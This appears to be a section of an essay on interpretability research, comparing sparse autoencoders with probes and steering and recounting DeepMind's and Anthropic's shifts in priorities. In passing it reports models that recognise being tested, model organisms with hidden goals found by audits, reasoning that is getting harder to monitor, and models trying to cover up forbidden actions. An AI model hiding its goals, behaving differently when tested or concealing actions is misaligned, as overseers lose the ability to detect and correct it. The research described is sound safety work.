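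In the **diffing** of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main intervention didn't need an SAE. Nanda and colleagues report that the best method for suppressing the model's awareness of being tested was a dense vector from a single pair of prompts. In 2024, they would have predicted that SAEs would make such an abstract concept easier to steer. The comparison is slightly unfair to the SAE features, because Anthropic hadn't standardised the lengths of the dense vectors, and a longer vector steers more strongly. According to Nanda and colleagues, the project began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, so the idea for the experiment didn't come from an SAE either.

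OpenAI's persona features are a better candidate for something the SAE contributed. A difference of means could also control the behaviour, but it didn't point researchers to characters such as villains or satirists. The researchers might still have thought of personas from reading the models' written reasoning, though probably later.

The features for recognising names are the hardest to imagine finding without an SAE. A researcher could now label a few thousand names by whether a model knows facts about them and train a probe in an afternoon, but there was little reason to try this before Obeso and Ferrando's result.

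A project that could have done without its SAE isn't necessarily a top-down success, because that depends largely on what would have replaced the SAE. If the replacement were the model's own neurons, as in Shone and Dunlap's audits, the success would still be bottom-up.

Natural Language Autoencoders are harder to classify as bottom-up or top-down, because they have no list of parts and nobody chooses a concept in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, for instance, that the explanations mention a user's gender or occupation when the text only implies it. The method discovers concepts without decomposing anything into parts, a combination that neither programme had described.

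### Known and unknown concepts

In most of these cases, the SAE was easy to replace when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) use this to draw a different division, between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones. They propose that SAEs are especially good for discovery, even if other tools are better for acting on known concepts.

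The difference is whether the concept is an input to the task or an output from it. Someone has to name the concept at the start to check whether a text mentions dogs or to make a model less sycophantic. When a researcher asks which concepts predict that a headline will get clicks, the concept is the answer. An "unknown" concept can still be a familiar one. Everybody understands surprise, but a researcher may not know beforehand that it predicts clicks.

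Peng and colleagues sort the published results accordingly. The large negative studies, by Kantamneni and colleagues and by the AxBench team, tested detection and steering, where the concept is given. The concept was also given in a study where SAEs did poorly at making a model forget dangerous knowledge about biology. Peng and colleagues discuss two of the positive results in detail.

One is a method for generating hypotheses, by Movva and colleagues. It has three steps:

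1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the texts, such as a large set of headlines.
2. Select the features that best predict a target, such as how many readers clicked.
3. Have a language model label the selected features, so that each label becomes a hypothesis about what attracts clicks.

Generating hypotheses from selected SAE features of the embeddings yielded more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. Selecting coordinates of the embeddings directly, without the SAE, also gave worse results, so the decomposition contributed to the improvement.

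The other example is Anthropic's tracing of computations inside a language model, which used methods closely related to SAEs. After the model finished a line ending in "grab it" and before it began the rhyming line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active. The model had apparently planned the rhyme in advance, and interventions supported this. Peng and colleagues stress how precise the "rabbit" feature was. A feature active on all animals couldn't have shown whether the model had already chosen "rabbit".

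They give two reasons why SAEs underperform when the concept is known. A reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, so a classifier on features has less information to use. Developers also train language models to follow instructions, which makes prompting a strong competitor to steering. The first reason is correct, but it can't fully explain the classifier results, because DeepMind's team had expected sparse probes to generalise better despite the lost information.

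The more original part of their argument is about errors. Suppose a "surprise" feature is active on only half of the headlines that express surprise. A monitor built on it would miss the other half. But a researcher studying clicks needs the feature only to form the hypothesis that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. They can then have a language model mark every headline for surprise and check whether the marked ones do. A faulty feature may waste the researcher's time, but it won't produce a false conclusion unless the separate check also fails.

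Other teams have used the same approach to study AI systems. Peng and colleagues cite one that compared two sizes of the open model OLMo 2 and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Another looked at human judgements collected for training chatbots and found that people preferred toxic replies surprisingly often and tended to reject replies that emphasised environmental sustainability.

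The proposal accounts for much of the evidence on steering and classifiers. It fits the evidence on audits less well, though audits should be the ideal case because the auditor doesn't know the hidden objective. In AuditBench, a list of active features gave little benefit on any type of model. In Anthropic's 2026 rerun of the auditing game, agents with an SAE did not reliably do better, although agents with a Natural Language Autoencoder did.

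One possible reason is that Movva and colleagues could use the number of clicks on each headline to rank the features, even though they didn't know which concept mattered. Model diffing similarly ranks features by how much they changed between two versions, and latent attribution ranks them by their estimated effect on a bad response. An auditor with only a list of active features has nothing to rank them by, and must recognise the important label among many ordinary ones. If this is right, SAEs are most useful when the concept is unknown but the researcher can measure what it is supposed to explain. The successful team in the original auditing game is a partial exception, though its prompt about "potentially concerning behaviors" also narrowed the search somewhat.

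Peng and colleagues don't claim that the division is absolute. They mention growing evidence, including Arad and colleagues' filtered features, that SAEs can compete on known concepts too, especially when cost is considered. They also discuss the view that the most important problems all involve known concepts, in which case their proposal would be true but wouldn't justify more work on SAEs. For safety, that view seems too pessimistic about discovery, because someone has to find out which concepts to monitor for before a monitor can be built.

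Their division also classifies tasks, whereas "bottom-up" and "top-down" classify methods. The same SAE can be a poor choice for detecting requests for malware but a good one for finding out why a team's detector flags so many harmless messages.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Both laboratories behind much of this research have changed how they describe it. On 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that the DeepMind team had moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team chooses problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence go well, and measures progress on "proxy tasks", such as finding the hidden goal of a model organism.

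Their experience with SAEs was one of the reasons. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress by how accurately and sparsely the SAEs reconstructed activations. Nanda and colleagues now think this was a mistake, because nobody knew what a given reduction in error would make possible. They learned more when they tried SAEs on actual tasks. Much like Peng and colleagues, they concluded that SAEs are a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but that someone who already knows what they want to study is better off building a dataset for it. The team cut back its work on SAEs because the results didn't justify the field's level of investment, though it did not regard the technique as useless. Later that month, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a new public collection of SAEs and related tools.

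The team now starts with prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and turns to complicated methods only when these fail. This isn't simply a move to the top-down side, because prompting and reading the model's reasoning don't involve internal directions and so aren't top-down interpretability in Zou and colleagues' sense. Nanda and colleagues would also welcome a complex bottom-up method that demonstrably worked, and they still consider ambitious reverse-engineering one reasonable bet among several.

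They replace the old division with two other questions, whether a method uses the model's internals and whether its purpose is to understand the model. They define mechanistic interpretability as using internals to understand the model. The team used to do only work that met both conditions, and now accepts work that meets either. Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested used internals for control, so it counts as "model internals" work and not as interpretability. By the same reasoning, steering and classifiers would mostly fall outside interpretability, while audits and diffing would fall inside it. This division is nearly the same as the one Peng and colleagues draw between known and unknown concepts.

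DeepMind's team has therefore stopped using the distinction to choose research. Nanda and colleagues say the new work isn't really mechanistic interpretability, and that whether it is doesn't matter much.

Some commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* did not accept this as neutral. One, a longstanding critic who linked to Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another objected from the opposite direction, arguing that important science usually comes from open-ended curiosity and that Newton or Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Nanda and colleagues concede this might be true, and say members of their own team disagree about how much undirected research to do. They think researchers already do plenty of it because they enjoy it.

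### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's change came a year later. In 2025, its chief executive, Amodei, had described the original programme of mechanistic interpretability as opening the black box and understanding all its pieces. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main focus had historically been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, which is almost word for word the definition of bottom-up interpretability. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research on model cognition "at different levels of abstraction".

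Lindsey gives practical reasons. Models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs may miss more problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions have also created a need for investigations, which often depend on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team now focuses on detecting misalignment that models don't express in words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside more basic science.

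These reasons are mostly about urgency, and none is an argument that decomposition was the wrong idea. The team could have given them even if SAEs had beaten linear probes at everything. Its researchers also kept working on SAEs during the shift. In a note on turn-averaged SAEs in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson call SAEs a valuable tool.

Anthropic, then, has given up the commitment to start at the lowest level and finish there before the work becomes useful. It hasn't moved to the top-down side, and unlike DeepMind's team, it has kept the distinction between bottom-up and top-down work, because studying a model at different levels of abstraction presupposes that there are lower and higher levels to start from.
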